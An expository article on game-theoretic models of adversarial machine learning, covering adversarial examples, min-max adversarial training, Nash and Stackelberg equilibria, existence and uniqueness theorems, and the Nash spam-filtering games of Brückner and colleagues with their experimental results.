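# Nash equilibria in adversarial machine learning: existence, multiplicity and the gap to Pareto optimality

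## The adversarial training game and what counts as an equilibrium

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems that have to work against an opponent. In spam filtering, for example, spammers redesign their messages to get past filters, so the messages a filter receives in use differ from its training data. Image recognition has a related weakness, in that a change to a picture that no person would notice can lead a neural network to mislabel it.

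Many researchers describe this contest as a game between two players. The classifier represents whoever trains the model and wants few errors, while the adversary changes the inputs that the model will face. Researchers most often look for a Nash equilibrium (Nash, 1950), a pair of choices that neither player can improve on by changing only their own choice. There may be no equilibrium or several, and an equilibrium may leave both players worse off than they need be. Which of these holds depends on details such as which models the classifier may use, what exactly the adversary wants, and who moves first.

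### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, stored as an array of numbers, $x$. An adversarial example is a second array, $\tilde{x}$, that looks identical to the first when displayed as a picture but that the same network labels as something else. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) expresses this closeness as a very small distance $\|x-\tilde{x}\|$. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that other networks often misclassified the same altered pictures, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on different examples. An attacker therefore does not always need a copy of the model under attack. Linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*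 (2014) pointed out.

An obvious remedy is to put adversarial examples into the training data. Researchers had this idea early, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* records that it was impractical at first, because every round of training contained a costly search for the altered inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) later gave the remedy its standard mathematical form. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the examples as they come. The 2017 paper first fixes an attack model, which is a precise statement of what the adversary may do to an input, and then looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss after the adversary has done its worst:

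$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $(x,y)$ an input and its correct label drawn from the data distribution $D$, and $\ell$ the loss, which is high when the model's answer is bad. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far the adversary may move an input. A common choice for small colour images is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets the adversary change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

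For fixed parameters, the inner maximisation finds the permitted version of each input that has the highest loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those versions. Practitioners alternate between the two on small batches of data. The inner search usually takes a few steps, each moving the input in the direction that raises the loss and then pulling it back inside the budget. The outer step is an ordinary training update.

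The expectation in the formula is the adversarial risk of $\theta$. It equals the ordinary expected loss when $\varepsilon$ is zero and never decreases as the budget $\varepsilon$ grows. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) adds that allowing wider or deeper networks never raises the lowest achievable risk, because the larger class still contains every smaller network.

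### From a training problem to a game

The formula contains two opposed optimisations, but it is not yet a game, which needs players, a strategy set for each player, and a payoff for each combination of strategies.

The classifier's strategy set is its hypothesis class, for example all networks of one architecture, and a strategy is one setting $\theta$ of the parameters. The adversary's strategy is an attack $a$, a rule that assigns to every labelled input an altered input within distance $\varepsilon$. If the two players choose $\theta$ and $a$, the expected loss is

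$$L(\theta,a)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(\theta,a(x,y),y)\big].$$

The classifier minimizes $L$ and the adversary maximizes it. One player's loss is exactly the other's gain, so the game is zero-sum.

An attack is a rule for all inputs at once, whereas the training formula searches for the worst point separately around each input. The two are equivalent because the best rule against a fixed $\theta$ picks the worst point for every input. This needs a proof when the data come from a continuous distribution, and *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) provides one. In the paper, the adversary can choose any distribution of altered data in which no input moves further than $\varepsilon$ and no label changes. This allows the adversary to spread a single input randomly over the permitted region. The paper shows that, against a fixed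 classifier, such an adversary has exactly the same power as one that sends each input to a single worst point.

Adversarial training is the problem $\min_\theta \max_a L(\theta,a)$, in which the adversary sees the parameters $\theta$ before choosing an attack $a$. In the simultaneous game, both players commit without seeing the other's choice. A solution to the min-max problem consists of parameters $\theta^*$ and an attack that is a best reply to them, but $\theta^*$ need not be a best reply to that attack. Another network might do better against the same attack, but that doesn't make it a better solution, because the adversary would change its attack in response to the new network.

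Whether a simultaneous or a sequential game is the right model depends on the application. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) argue for simultaneous moves in spam filtering, their running example. Email providers do not publish full details of their filters, so a model in which the spammer reads the filter before writing the message is usually too pessimistic. Brückner and his coauthors accept that a sequential game fits better if senders can learn about the filter before they commit. If the provider can retrain after each campaign, a repeated simultaneous game fits better still.

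Brückner and colleagues also drop the zero-sum assumption. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam but rarely block legitimate messages. These aims conflict, but one is not the negative of the other, so each player has a separate cost function. The provider's cost is a weighted loss plus a penalty on the model's parameters, and the sender's is its own weighted loss plus a penalty for altering messages. In this general-sum game, a provider that prepares for the greatest possible damage may prepare for an attack that no sender would want to make.

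### Best responses and equilibrium

Let $c_C(\theta,a)$ be the classifier's cost and $c_A(\theta,a)$ the adversary's. A choice of strategy for every player is a profile. A best response to an opponent's strategy is one that does at least as well against it as any other available strategy. A profile $(\theta^*,a^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium when each part of it is a best response to the other:

$$c_C(\theta^*,a^*)\le c_C(\theta,a^*)\ \text{ for all } \theta, \qquad c_A(\theta^*,a^*)\le c_A(\theta^*,a)\ \text{ for all } a.$$

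In the zero-sum game $c_C$ is $L$ and $c_A$ is $-L$, and the two conditions join into one line:

$$L(\theta^*,a)\le L(\theta^*,a^*)\le L(\theta,a^*)\quad\text{for all } \theta \text{ and } a.$$

A point with this property is a saddle point of $L$, since the loss is at a maximum in the adversary's direction and at a minimum in the classifier's. The term can mislead because *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* calls the min-max training problem a "saddle point problem", and that problem may well have a solution even when $L$ has no saddle point.

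A table of error rates makes the definition concrete. Suppose that the classifier has two models to choose from and the adversary two attacks.

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second classifier | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The first classifier with the second attack is an equilibrium, because switching classifiers would raise the error rate from 0.3 to 0.4 and switching attacks would lower it to 0.2. No other cell in the table is an equilibrium. The classifier's best outcome is the cell with an error rate of 0.1, but the adversary would then switch attacks and raise the rate to 0.4.

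The Nash gap measures how far a profile is from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by deviating alone. With the second classifier and the first attack, the gap is 0.3, because the adversary could gain 0.3 and the other player nothing. With the first classifier and the first attack, it is 0.2, because each player could gain 0.1. At the equilibrium, it is zero. A profile is an approximate equilibrium if no player can gain more than some small amount $\delta$ by deviating alone. Computers find most solutions only to a tolerance, so an approximate equilibrium is often the most that anyone can verify.

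The definition does not guarantee that exactly one profile will satisfy it. If the 0.4 in the table were 0.3, both classifiers would have the same error rate against the second attack, the adversary would have no reason to switch attacks against either, and there would be two equilibria. In a zero-sum game all equilibria have the same value, and combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. If instead the two numbers in the second row of the original table were swapped, so that the second classifier had an error rate of 0.4 under the first attack and 0.1 under the second, no cell would be an equilibrium. From 0.2 the adversary would move to 0.3, the classifier to 0.1, the adversary to 0.4, and the classifier back to 0.2.

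The swapped table regains an equilibrium if the players can randomise. A pure strategy is a single choice, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices, with expected loss as the payoff. If the classifier uses the first model with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25, and the adversary chooses each attack with probability 0.5, the expected error rate is 0.25. It stays at 0.25 if either player alone changes strategy, so neither can gain by doing so. In a real system, the classifier plays a mixed strategy by keeping several models and drawing one at random for each input. The adversary may know the probabilities, but it has to commit to an altered input before it knows which model was drawn.

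### When the two values meet

In a zero-sum game there is a second way to recognise an equilibrium, which looks at the two orders of play separately. The min-max value is the loss when the classifier commits first and the adversary replies. The max-min value is the loss when the adversary commits first:

$$\overline{V}=\min_\theta\max_a L(\theta,a),\qquad \underline{V}=\max_a\min_\theta L(\theta,a).$$

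The lower value $\underline{V}$ never exceeds the upper value $\overline{V}$. For any classifier $\theta'$ and any attack $a'$, the best reply to $a'$ leaves a loss of at most $L(\theta',a')$, and the worst attack on $\theta'$ causes a loss of at least $L(\theta',a')$. The first loss is therefore never greater than the second, even when $a'$ is chosen to maximize the first, which gives $\underline{V}$, and $\theta'$ to minimize the second, which gives $\overline{V}$. The difference $\overline{V}-\underline{V}$ is the duality gap. It measures how much worse a player does by committing first instead of replying to the opponent's choice.

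A zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when both values are attained and the duality gap is zero. For one direction, suppose that $(\theta^*,a^*)$ is an equilibrium. No attack does more damage to $\theta^*$ than $a^*$, so the min-max value is at most $L(\theta^*,a^*)$. No classifier does better against $a^*$ than $\theta^*$, so the max-min value is at least $L(\theta^*,a^*)$. Since the max-min value cannot be the larger of the two, both equal $L(\theta^*,a^*)$, and $\theta^*$ and $a^*$ attain them. For the other direction, let $\theta^*$ attain the min-max value and $a^*$ the max-min value. Then

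$$\underline{V}=\min_\theta L(\theta,a^*)\le L(\theta^*,a^*)\le\max_a L(\theta^*,a)=\overline{V}.$$

If the two ends are equal, everything between them is equal too. So $\theta^*$ is a best response to $a^*$ and $a^*$ to $\theta^*$.

In the original table, the worst-case error rate is 0.3 for the first classifier and 0.4 for the second, so the min-max value is 0.3. The lowest error rate the classifier can reach is 0.1 against the first attack and 0.3 against the second, so the max-min value is also 0.3. Both values equal the error rate in the equilibrium cell. In the swapped table, the min-max value is 0.3 and the max-min value is 0.2. This gap is another sign that the table has no pure equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium's value, 0.25, lies between the two.

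Sometimes no strategy attains a player's best value. For example, if a network trained with a logarithmic loss can separate its data perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite weights are optimal. Meunier and colleagues face the same problem in their game, where an optimal strategy for the adversary always exists but an optimal mixture of classifiers may not. They therefore define a $\delta$-approximate equilibrium, in which the adversary's strategy must attain the max-min value exactly, while the classifier's adversarial risk may exceed that value by at most $\delta$. The Nash gap of such a profile is at most $\delta$, so their definition is somewhat stricter than one that only limits what each player could gain separately.

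### Commitment and joint improvement

If one player moves first, the appropriate solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader commits to a strategy, anticipating that the follower will see it and choose a best response. Gao and colleagues define this equilibrium for the zero-sum case with the classifier as leader. The follower must have at least one best response to every strategy the leader might choose, and the leader's strategy must minimize the loss that results from the follower's best response. The leader therefore solves the min-max problem, and the loss at the solution is $\overline{V}$. If the adversary leads instead, the loss is $\underline{V}$.

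A Stackelberg equilibrium can exist where a Nash equilibrium does not. In the swapped table, a classifier that moves first picks the first model, the adversary replies with the second attack, and the error rate is 0.3. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium because the classifier cannot change its model after the adversary replies. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because switching to the second model would lower the error rate against that attack to 0.1. Training a robust network by solving the min-max problem therefore does not by itself establish that neither the attacker nor the defender could do better by changing strategy alone.

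An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In a zero-sum game, every outcome is Pareto optimal because whatever one player gains the other loses, so all four cells of the original table qualify. The concept is therefore informative only in general-sum games, such as the one between the email provider and the spammer. An equilibrium in such a game can fail to be Pareto optimal because an equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing alone, and the players may need to change together to reach an outcome they both prefer.

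### Two existence theorems

Two theorems from 1952 give conditions that guarantee at least one equilibrium. In economics, players maximise payoffs, so the classifier's payoff is the negative of the loss.

The first concerns pure strategies and goes back to Gérard Debreu, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* sets it as an exercise. A game has a pure Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy set is a non-empty, compact and convex subset of Euclidean space, and every payoff function is continuous in the whole profile and quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. Compact here means closed and bounded. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A payoff is quasi-concave in a player's own strategy if, whatever the other players do, any strategy on the line between two strategies gives at least the lower of their two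 payoffs. According to lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm (2015), the strategy sets may lie in any locally convex Hausdorff space, a much wider family than Euclidean spaces that includes many spaces of functions.

The second theorem comes from *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952). A game with finitely many players has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each set of pure strategies is a compact Hausdorff space and each payoff is a continuous real-valued function of the profile. Neither the strategy sets nor the payoffs have to satisfy any convexity condition.

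For every profile of mixed strategies, Glicksberg's proof takes the set of each player's best responses to the other players' strategies. Compactness and continuity ensure that this set is not empty. The set is also convex, because expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, so any blend of two best responses is also a best response. The pure-strategy theorem has to assume quasi-concavity to get this convexity. Continuity also ensures that the best responses have a closed graph, which means that a limit of best responses is a best response to the limit. A fixed-point theorem then yields a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others, which is an equilibrium. Glicksberg also notes that the equality of min-max and max-min values for continuous zero-sum games follows immediately.

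Of these hypotheses, quasi-concavity is the one most clearly in doubt for a neural network. A network with two hidden units can compute $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)=x$. Swapping the two units along with their weights gives a different point in parameter space but the same function. Halfway between the two points, every weight is zero and the network outputs zero for every input. The midpoint of two equally good strategies can therefore be worse than both, which quasi-concavity rules out. The same swap is possible in any larger network. The adversary's payoff can also fail to be quasi-concave, because the loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks within the permitted distance of one input.

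Letting the classifier choose a function directly instead of a list of weights does not solve the problem, because the strategy set is then not convex. The average of two functions that a given architecture can compute is often a function that only a larger network can compute.

Compactness and continuity are easier to secure. The set of all weight vectors is unbounded and so not compact, but capping the size of the weights makes it compact. With such a cap and the usual piecewise-linear activation functions, Gao and colleagues prove that the network's output changes at a limited rate as its weights or inputs change, and that the same holds for three common losses, including squared error and cross-entropy. The exception is the 0/1 loss, which counts errors and is what people usually mean by a model's accuracy, because it jumps when an input crosses the boundary between two labels. *Nash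 Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) reviews how much discontinuity the existence theorems allow. For two-player zero-sum games, a 1958 theorem by Maurice Sion requires only semicontinuity, which permits jumps in one direction only. Sion also gave a game in which semicontinuity fails at a single point and no pure equilibrium exists.

Gao and colleagues go further and write that for networks of fixed structure Nash equilibria "do not exist". Showing that a theorem's hypothesis fails is not enough to establish this, because the theorems give sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. For example, a set of two classifiers is not convex, yet the game in the original table has a pure equilibrium. Showing that a particular game between networks has no pure equilibrium requires a counterexample, and several researchers have built them. Glicksberg's theorem still applies when the training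 set is finite, the weights are capped and the loss is continuous, so a mixed equilibrium exists however irregular the network is.

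## The case for convex games with one equilibrium

One way to avoid these difficulties is to design the game so that the 1952 theorem on pure strategies applies. The modeller restricts the classifier to a convex family of models, gives both players convex cost functions, and adds conditions that allow only one equilibrium. This rules out many models, but it gives a single prediction of what each side will do, and known algorithms provably find the equilibrium.

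The early examples came from spam filtering. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that a classifier can degrade quickly once adversaries learn to defeat it, and that the only remedy at the time was to keep rebuilding it by hand. They treated classification as a game and derived a classifier that is optimal given the adversary's optimal strategy. In their spam experiments, it could greatly outperform a classifier trained in the standard way. A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that no real attacker has the perfect knowledge of the classifier that this approach assumes. The simultaneous game of Brückner and colleagues assumes somewhat less. The sender knows the provider's costs and possible filters, but doesn't see which filter the provider has chosen.

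It matters whether such a game has one equilibrium or several, because the equilibria of a general-sum game, unlike those of a zero-sum game, are not interchangeable. If the provider plays its part of one equilibrium and the sender plays its part of another, both may end up with arbitrarily high costs. Brückner and colleagues therefore consider it rational to play an equilibrium strategy only if both players move simultaneously, know both cost functions and all the available strategies, minimise their own costs, and face a game with exactly one equilibrium. The first three conditions depend on the application, but the modeller can secure the fourth through the choice of cost functions.

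### The costs of the provider and the sender

The game starts from $n$ labelled emails. Email $i$ is a vector $x_i$ of features, such as which words it contains, and its label $y_i$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. The provider chooses a vector of weights $\theta$, and the filter blocks a message when its score $\theta^\top x$ is positive. The sender, who stands for all senders of email, honest and dishonest, replaces each $x_i$ with an altered version $x'_i$. In the two versions of the game that Brückner and colleagues tested, the costs are

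$$c_C(\theta,x')=\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\,\ell_C(\theta^\top x'_i,y_i)+\frac{\rho_C}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

$$c_A(\theta,x')=\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\ell_A(\theta^\top x'_i,y_i)+\frac{\rho_A}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|x'_i-x_i\|^2.$$

The positive weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ measure how much each email matters to each player, and each set sums to 1. A provider might give legitimate mail a high weight because blocking it can lose customers, while a missed spam message uses only some storage and processing. The last term in each line is that player's penalty, or regulariser, and $\rho_C$ and $\rho_A$ set its strength. The sender is penalised for changes because a heavily altered advertisement no longer sells anything.

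Ideally, the provider's loss would count the filter's mistakes and the sender's would count blocked messages, but Brückner and colleagues replace these discontinuous counts with smooth approximations. In Nash logistic regression, the provider's loss for a message with score $z$ is $\log(1+e^{-yz})$ and the sender's is $\log(1+e^{z})$, which is high for any message the filter blocks, whatever its label. The Nash support vector machine instead uses a loss that is zero for messages safely on the right side of the boundary, rises linearly for those well on the wrong side, and curves smoothly in between.

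These formulas show why the worst-case assumption does not fit. On a spam message, one loss rises as the other falls, but on a legitimate message, where $y=-1$, the two losses are the same function, because neither the provider nor an honest sender wants the filter to block it. A zero-sum adversary would disguise even honest newsletters as spam, since this also raises the provider's loss.

In the logistic game with equal weights, the sender's best response follows from setting the derivative of the cost to zero. Unless the altered email runs into the edge of the permitted set, it is

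$$x'_i=x_i-\frac{\sigma(\theta^\top x'_i)}{\rho_A}\,\theta,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sender moves every email directly against the filter's weights, by at most $\|\theta\|/\rho_A$. The model lets the sender change legitimate emails as well as spam, but an email with a strongly negative score hardly moves, because $\sigma$ is then close to zero. Brückner and colleagues observed this pattern in equilibria computed on real emails. On messages from a commercial email provider, the sender in Nash logistic regression added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2, but added 0.7 words to each legitimate message and deleted 1.0.

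The worst-case approach still has an advantage when the provider knows nothing about its opponent's aims, because the min-max strategy gives the lowest cost that the provider can guarantee. Brückner and Scheffer concede in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009) that an opponent who accepts higher costs just to do harm can make an equilibrium strategy costlier for the provider than the min-max strategy.

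### Why an equilibrium exists

The score $\theta^\top x'_i$ is linear in the weights when the email is fixed, and linear in the email when the weights are fixed. A convex function of a linear function is convex, so with convex losses each player's total loss is convex in that player's own strategy. The regularisers are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, so adding them makes each player's cost strongly convex in that player's own strategy. If the two strategy sets are also non-empty, compact and convex, the pure-strategy theorem applies, so at least one equilibrium exists.

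Brückner and colleagues make the sets compact by capping the length of the weight vector and of each email vector, and the cap can be large enough to have no practical effect. Convexity of the sender's set is less natural, because a real message either contains a word or does not, while a convex set also includes messages that contain half a word. Brückner and colleagues expect that allowing such messages typically makes the filter more defensive than is optimal, but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

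### Why there is only one

Strong convexity gives each player exactly one best response to any strategy of the opponent, but there may still be many equilibria. Suppose two players choose numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, and both have the cost $(a-b)^2$. Each player's best response is to copy the other's number, so every pair with $a=b$ is an equilibrium.

A 1965 theorem by J. Ben Rosen excludes such cases. Let $s$ be a profile, and let $g(s)$ be the pseudo-gradient, a vector that stacks the derivatives of each player's cost with respect to that player's own strategy. Each player's block may have its own positive multiplier, since multiplying a cost by a positive constant does not affect what its owner prefers. Rosen's condition is that the pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone, so that for any two different profiles $s$ and $t$,

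$$\big(g(s)-g(t)\big)^\top(s-t)>0.$$

Two equilibria cannot satisfy this condition. If $s$ is an equilibrium, no player can lower their cost with a small step towards $t$, so $g(s)^\top(t-s)\ge 0$. If $t$ is also an equilibrium, then $g(t)^\top(s-t)\ge 0$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(g(s)-g(t))^\top(s-t)\le 0$, which contradicts the condition.

Strict monotonicity is hard to check directly, so Brückner and colleagues use a sufficient condition. The pseudo-Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. If it is positive definite at every profile, meaning that $q^\top Jq>0$ for every non-zero vector $q$, then $g$ is strictly monotone. In the copying game, $J$ has the rows $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$, so $q^\top Jq$ is zero for $q=(1,1)$, the direction of the line of equilibria.

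For the spam game, Brückner and colleagues treat each email as a separate player with the sender's cost function, which lets each email have its own multiplier. They write $J$ as the sum of three matrices and show that one is positive definite and the other two are positive semidefinite.

One matrix contains the curvatures, or second derivatives, of the losses. Its structure is easiest to see with a single email and a single feature, where up to scaling it has the rows $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$, with $a$ the curvature of the provider's loss and $b$ that of the sender's. For $q=(q_1,q_2)$,

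$$q^\top\begin{pmatrix}a&a\\ b&b\end{pmatrix}q=(q_1+q_2)(a q_1+b q_2).$$

If $a=b$, this is $a(q_1+q_2)^2$ and never negative. If $a \neq b$, some $q$ makes it negative. For example, it is $-2$ when $a=1$, $b=4$ and $q=(2,-1)$. Brückner and colleagues therefore require the two losses to have equal curvature at every score, and call this a crucial restriction. The logistic pair meets it because $\log(1+e^{-z})$ and $\log(1+e^{z})$ have the same second derivative. The weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ can still differ freely as long as the cost of altering one email does not depend on the changes to the others.

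The part that is positive definite sets the strength of the two penalties against the slopes of the losses. It leads to the bound

$$\rho_C\,\rho_A>\frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_C\lambda_A}\sum_{i=1}^n u_iv_i.$$

Here $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_A$ are the smallest curvatures of the two regularisers before multiplication by $\rho_C$ and $\rho_A$, and $\tau$ is the largest possible value of $\tfrac12|\ell_C'+\ell_A'|$, where $\ell_C'$ and $\ell_A'$ are the two slopes. The remaining matrix contains the regularisers' curvature above these minimums, so it is positive semidefinite and adding it preserves positive definiteness.

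In Nash logistic regression, $\lambda_C$ is 1, $\lambda_A$ is $1/n$, and $\tau$ is less than 1, so it is enough that $\rho_C\rho_A\ge n\sum_i u_iv_i$. With equal weights, every $u_i$ and $v_i$ is $1/n$, the sum is $1/n$, and the condition becomes

$$\rho_C\ge\frac{1}{\rho_A}.$$

The easier it is for the sender to alter emails, the more strongly the provider must regularise. Brückner and colleagues consider this sensible, because a filter should not follow its training data closely if future data will look very different. The formula for $\tau$ also implies that, as in the copying game, the risk of several equilibria is greatest where the players' interests agree. They agree on legitimate mail, where the two slopes are equal and half their sum can approach 1. On spam the slopes have opposite signs and partly cancel, so half their sum stays below $\tfrac12$ in size.

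A positive definite pseudo-Jacobian also helps in finding the equilibrium. One of the two algorithms in the paper computes both players' best responses to the current profile and moves part of the way towards them, with a step size that reduces a weighted version of the Nash gap. The other, an extragradient method, takes a trial step along the players' gradients and then uses the gradients at the trial point for the actual step. Both converge to the equilibrium when the conditions hold. In the paper's experiments, they reached the same solution from random starting points whenever the bound was met.

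### The error in the 2009 proof

The conditions are this elaborate because the proof of an earlier, simpler theorem was faulty. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer claimed that the equilibrium is unique if the regularisers are strictly convex, the losses are convex, and one loss rises with the score while the other falls. They set no minimum strength for the regularisation. Brückner and colleagues report that Christian Kanzow, a co-author of their later paper, found the flaw in 2010.

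The 2009 proof also split the pseudo-Jacobian into parts and relied on the eigenvalues of each part. Positive eigenvalues imply positive definiteness for a symmetric matrix, but a pseudo-Jacobian is generally not symmetric, and then the inference is invalid. For example, the matrix $M$ with rows $(1,1)$ and $(4,4)$ has eigenvalues 0 and 5, yet $q^\top M q=-2$ for $q=(2,-1)$. The 2009 proof made this inference about the matrix of curvatures. It is also invalid to add up eigenvalues from separate parts. The matrix with rows $(1,10)$ and $(0,1)$ and the matrix with rows $(1,0)$ and $(10,1)$ each have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has an eigenvalue of $-8$.

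The corrected theorem drops the condition on rising and falling losses and instead requires equal curvature and the bound on the penalties. Neither set of conditions implies the other. Nash logistic regression satisfies the new conditions but fails the old one, because both losses rise with the score on legitimate mail. The flaw leaves the 2009 claim unproved but does not show that it is false.

### Tests on later emails

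A unique equilibrium is of little use to an email provider if the resulting filter is poor. Brückner and colleagues tested their filter on four collections of emails, each in chronological order. They trained each method on samples of the oldest messages and used it to classify the later ones. They scored the methods by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). A perfect filter has an F-measure of 1.

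| Collection | Emails | Period | F-measures of all methods lie within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email service provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 | 0.76–0.94 |
| Public mailing lists, plus trapped spam | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 | 0.87–0.99 |
| The authors' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 | 0.64–0.97 |
| TREC 2007 benchmark | 75,496 | April to July 2007 | 0.93–0.99 |

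Brückner and colleagues compared the two Nash models with four other methods. Logistic regression, the ordinary support vector machine (SVM) and an SVM with the smooth loss of the Nash version all ignore the adversary. The fourth method, Invar-SVM, trains against a worst-case adversary who may delete up to 25 words from each spam message. They divided the later emails of each collection into 20 periods, which gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods, and counted a win whenever one method's F-measure was significantly higher at the 5% level. The table shows wins and losses for the Nash models.

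| | SVM | Logistic regression | SVM with smooth loss | Invar-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 57–8 | 59–5 | 70–2 | 57–5 |
| Nash support vector machine | 65–2 | 71–2 | 74–2 | 57–3 |

The smooth loss cannot explain the advantage, since the SVM that used it without an adversary did worst of all. Invar-SVM lost to the ordinary SVM in 30 periods and beat it in only 20, so preparing for the worst case was slightly worse than ignoring the adversary in this test. This supports the objection to worst-case models, but not conclusively, because the adversary in Invar-SVM can only delete words, while the sender in the Nash models can also add them.

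The advantage also depended on how much the emails changed over time. On the TREC collection, which covers only a few months, all the methods performed about equally well. On the provider's emails, the Nash models' lead shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 messages. The Nash models' better-converging algorithm, which is based on best responses, took up to 150 times as long to train as the corresponding ordinary method.

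A more serious difficulty is that the theory assumes both players know $\rho_A$, which sets the sender's penalty for altering an email. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from a set of slightly newer emails and found that it had almost no effect on the F-measure there, even though it mattered for the later test emails. They fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine, values that did well on the newer emails across many settings of $\rho_C$. With $\rho_A=8$ and equal weights, the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique when $\rho_C$ is at least 0.125. But this guarantee applies to a game with a guessed penalty, and the spammers of 2010 may have been playing a different game. The results show that the equilibrium filter held up better over time than its competitors, but they don't show that real spammers were playing the equilibrium.

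### Linear classifiers in the zero-sum game

Convexity also helps in the zero-sum game of adversarial training. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who knows the target model's hypothesis class but has no access to the model itself. The attacker trains a generator against a stand-in classifier from that class, and the generator produces altered inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of the originals. If the stand-in is the best classifier in the class against these inputs, the attack does at least as much damage to every other classifier in the class.

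Bose and colleagues prove that the min-max and max-min values are equal if the loss is convex in the classifier's output, the hypothesis class is convex, the distance is convex, and the generator can be any measurable rule, including a randomized one. Their proof replaces the generator with the distribution of altered data it produces. The expected loss is linear in that distribution and convex in the classifier, and the set of possible distributions is convex and compact, so a minimax theorem by Ky Fan applies. This result does not require the loss to be convex in the input, an important difference from the spam game.

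They conclude that an equilibrium exists. Existence also requires that some classifier attains the lowest worst-case loss, which is not guaranteed for a logarithmic loss but holds for linear classifiers with a cap on the weights. Their theorem does not show that the equilibrium is unique, and in general the adversary has to randomise.

For logistic regression directly on the inputs, Bose and colleagues can write down an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Suppose that the adversary may change each coordinate of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The most damaging change to a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction hurts, giving $x-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$. The classifier's min-max problem is then

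$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-y\,\theta^\top x+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1}\big)\Big],$$

where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Let $\theta^*$ be a solution with no weight equal to zero. If the adversary fixes the attack that is worst for $\theta^*$, the classifier faces the same formula with $\theta^\top\mathrm{sign}(\theta^*)$ in place of $\|\theta\|_1$. The two expressions agree near $\theta^*$, because small changes do not flip any signs, so the derivative at $\theta^*$ is still zero. The new problem is convex, so a point with zero derivative is a global minimum. Hence $\theta^*$ is a best response to the attack, and the attack is a best response to $\theta^*$ by construction. If some weight is zero, all changes to that coordinate do equal damage to $\theta^*$, and the adversary has to choose the right one among them to keep $\theta^*$ optimal.

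The attack in this equilibrium applies the same shift to every input with a given label. The shifts move the averages of the two classes towards each other, which is the most effective attack on a linear classifier.

A related argument doesn't require knowing the adversary's costs. Suppose that the classifier picks $\theta$ from a compact convex set, that the loss is continuous and convex in $\theta$, and that the adversary responds to each $\theta$ with a distribution of inputs that varies continuously with $\theta$. For each $\theta$, consider the parameters that would do best on the inputs chosen in response to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some $\theta^*$ is among the best parameters for the inputs it provokes, so the classifier has no reason to retrain. The continuity assumption can fail if the adversary always picks the single worst input, because a tiny change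 in $\theta$ can make a completely different input the worst. An adversary who only gives more damaging inputs a higher probability can respond smoothly. There may be several such $\theta^*$, and a different $\theta$ may have a lower loss because the adversary would respond to it with easier inputs.

### The objection from deep networks

One objection is that the loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, so none of these theorems covers the networks that people most want to protect. Supporters of convex games can reply that the loss only needs to be convex in the parameters that the classifier chooses during the game. If a developer trains a network, then freezes every layer except the last and retrains only that one, the result is a linear classifier on fixed features. Bose and colleagues give this as one of the two main cases for their theorem, and the adversary may still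 alter the raw pixels. However, the frozen layers may already turn two images that look identical into very different features, and the last layer can only partly correct for this.

Brückner and colleagues similarly extend their game with kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two emails are. Kernels allow curved boundaries while keeping the model linear in its weights. However, the sender in their game chooses the altered features directly and must then find an actual email that has those features. Finding that email is a separate and generally non-convex problem.

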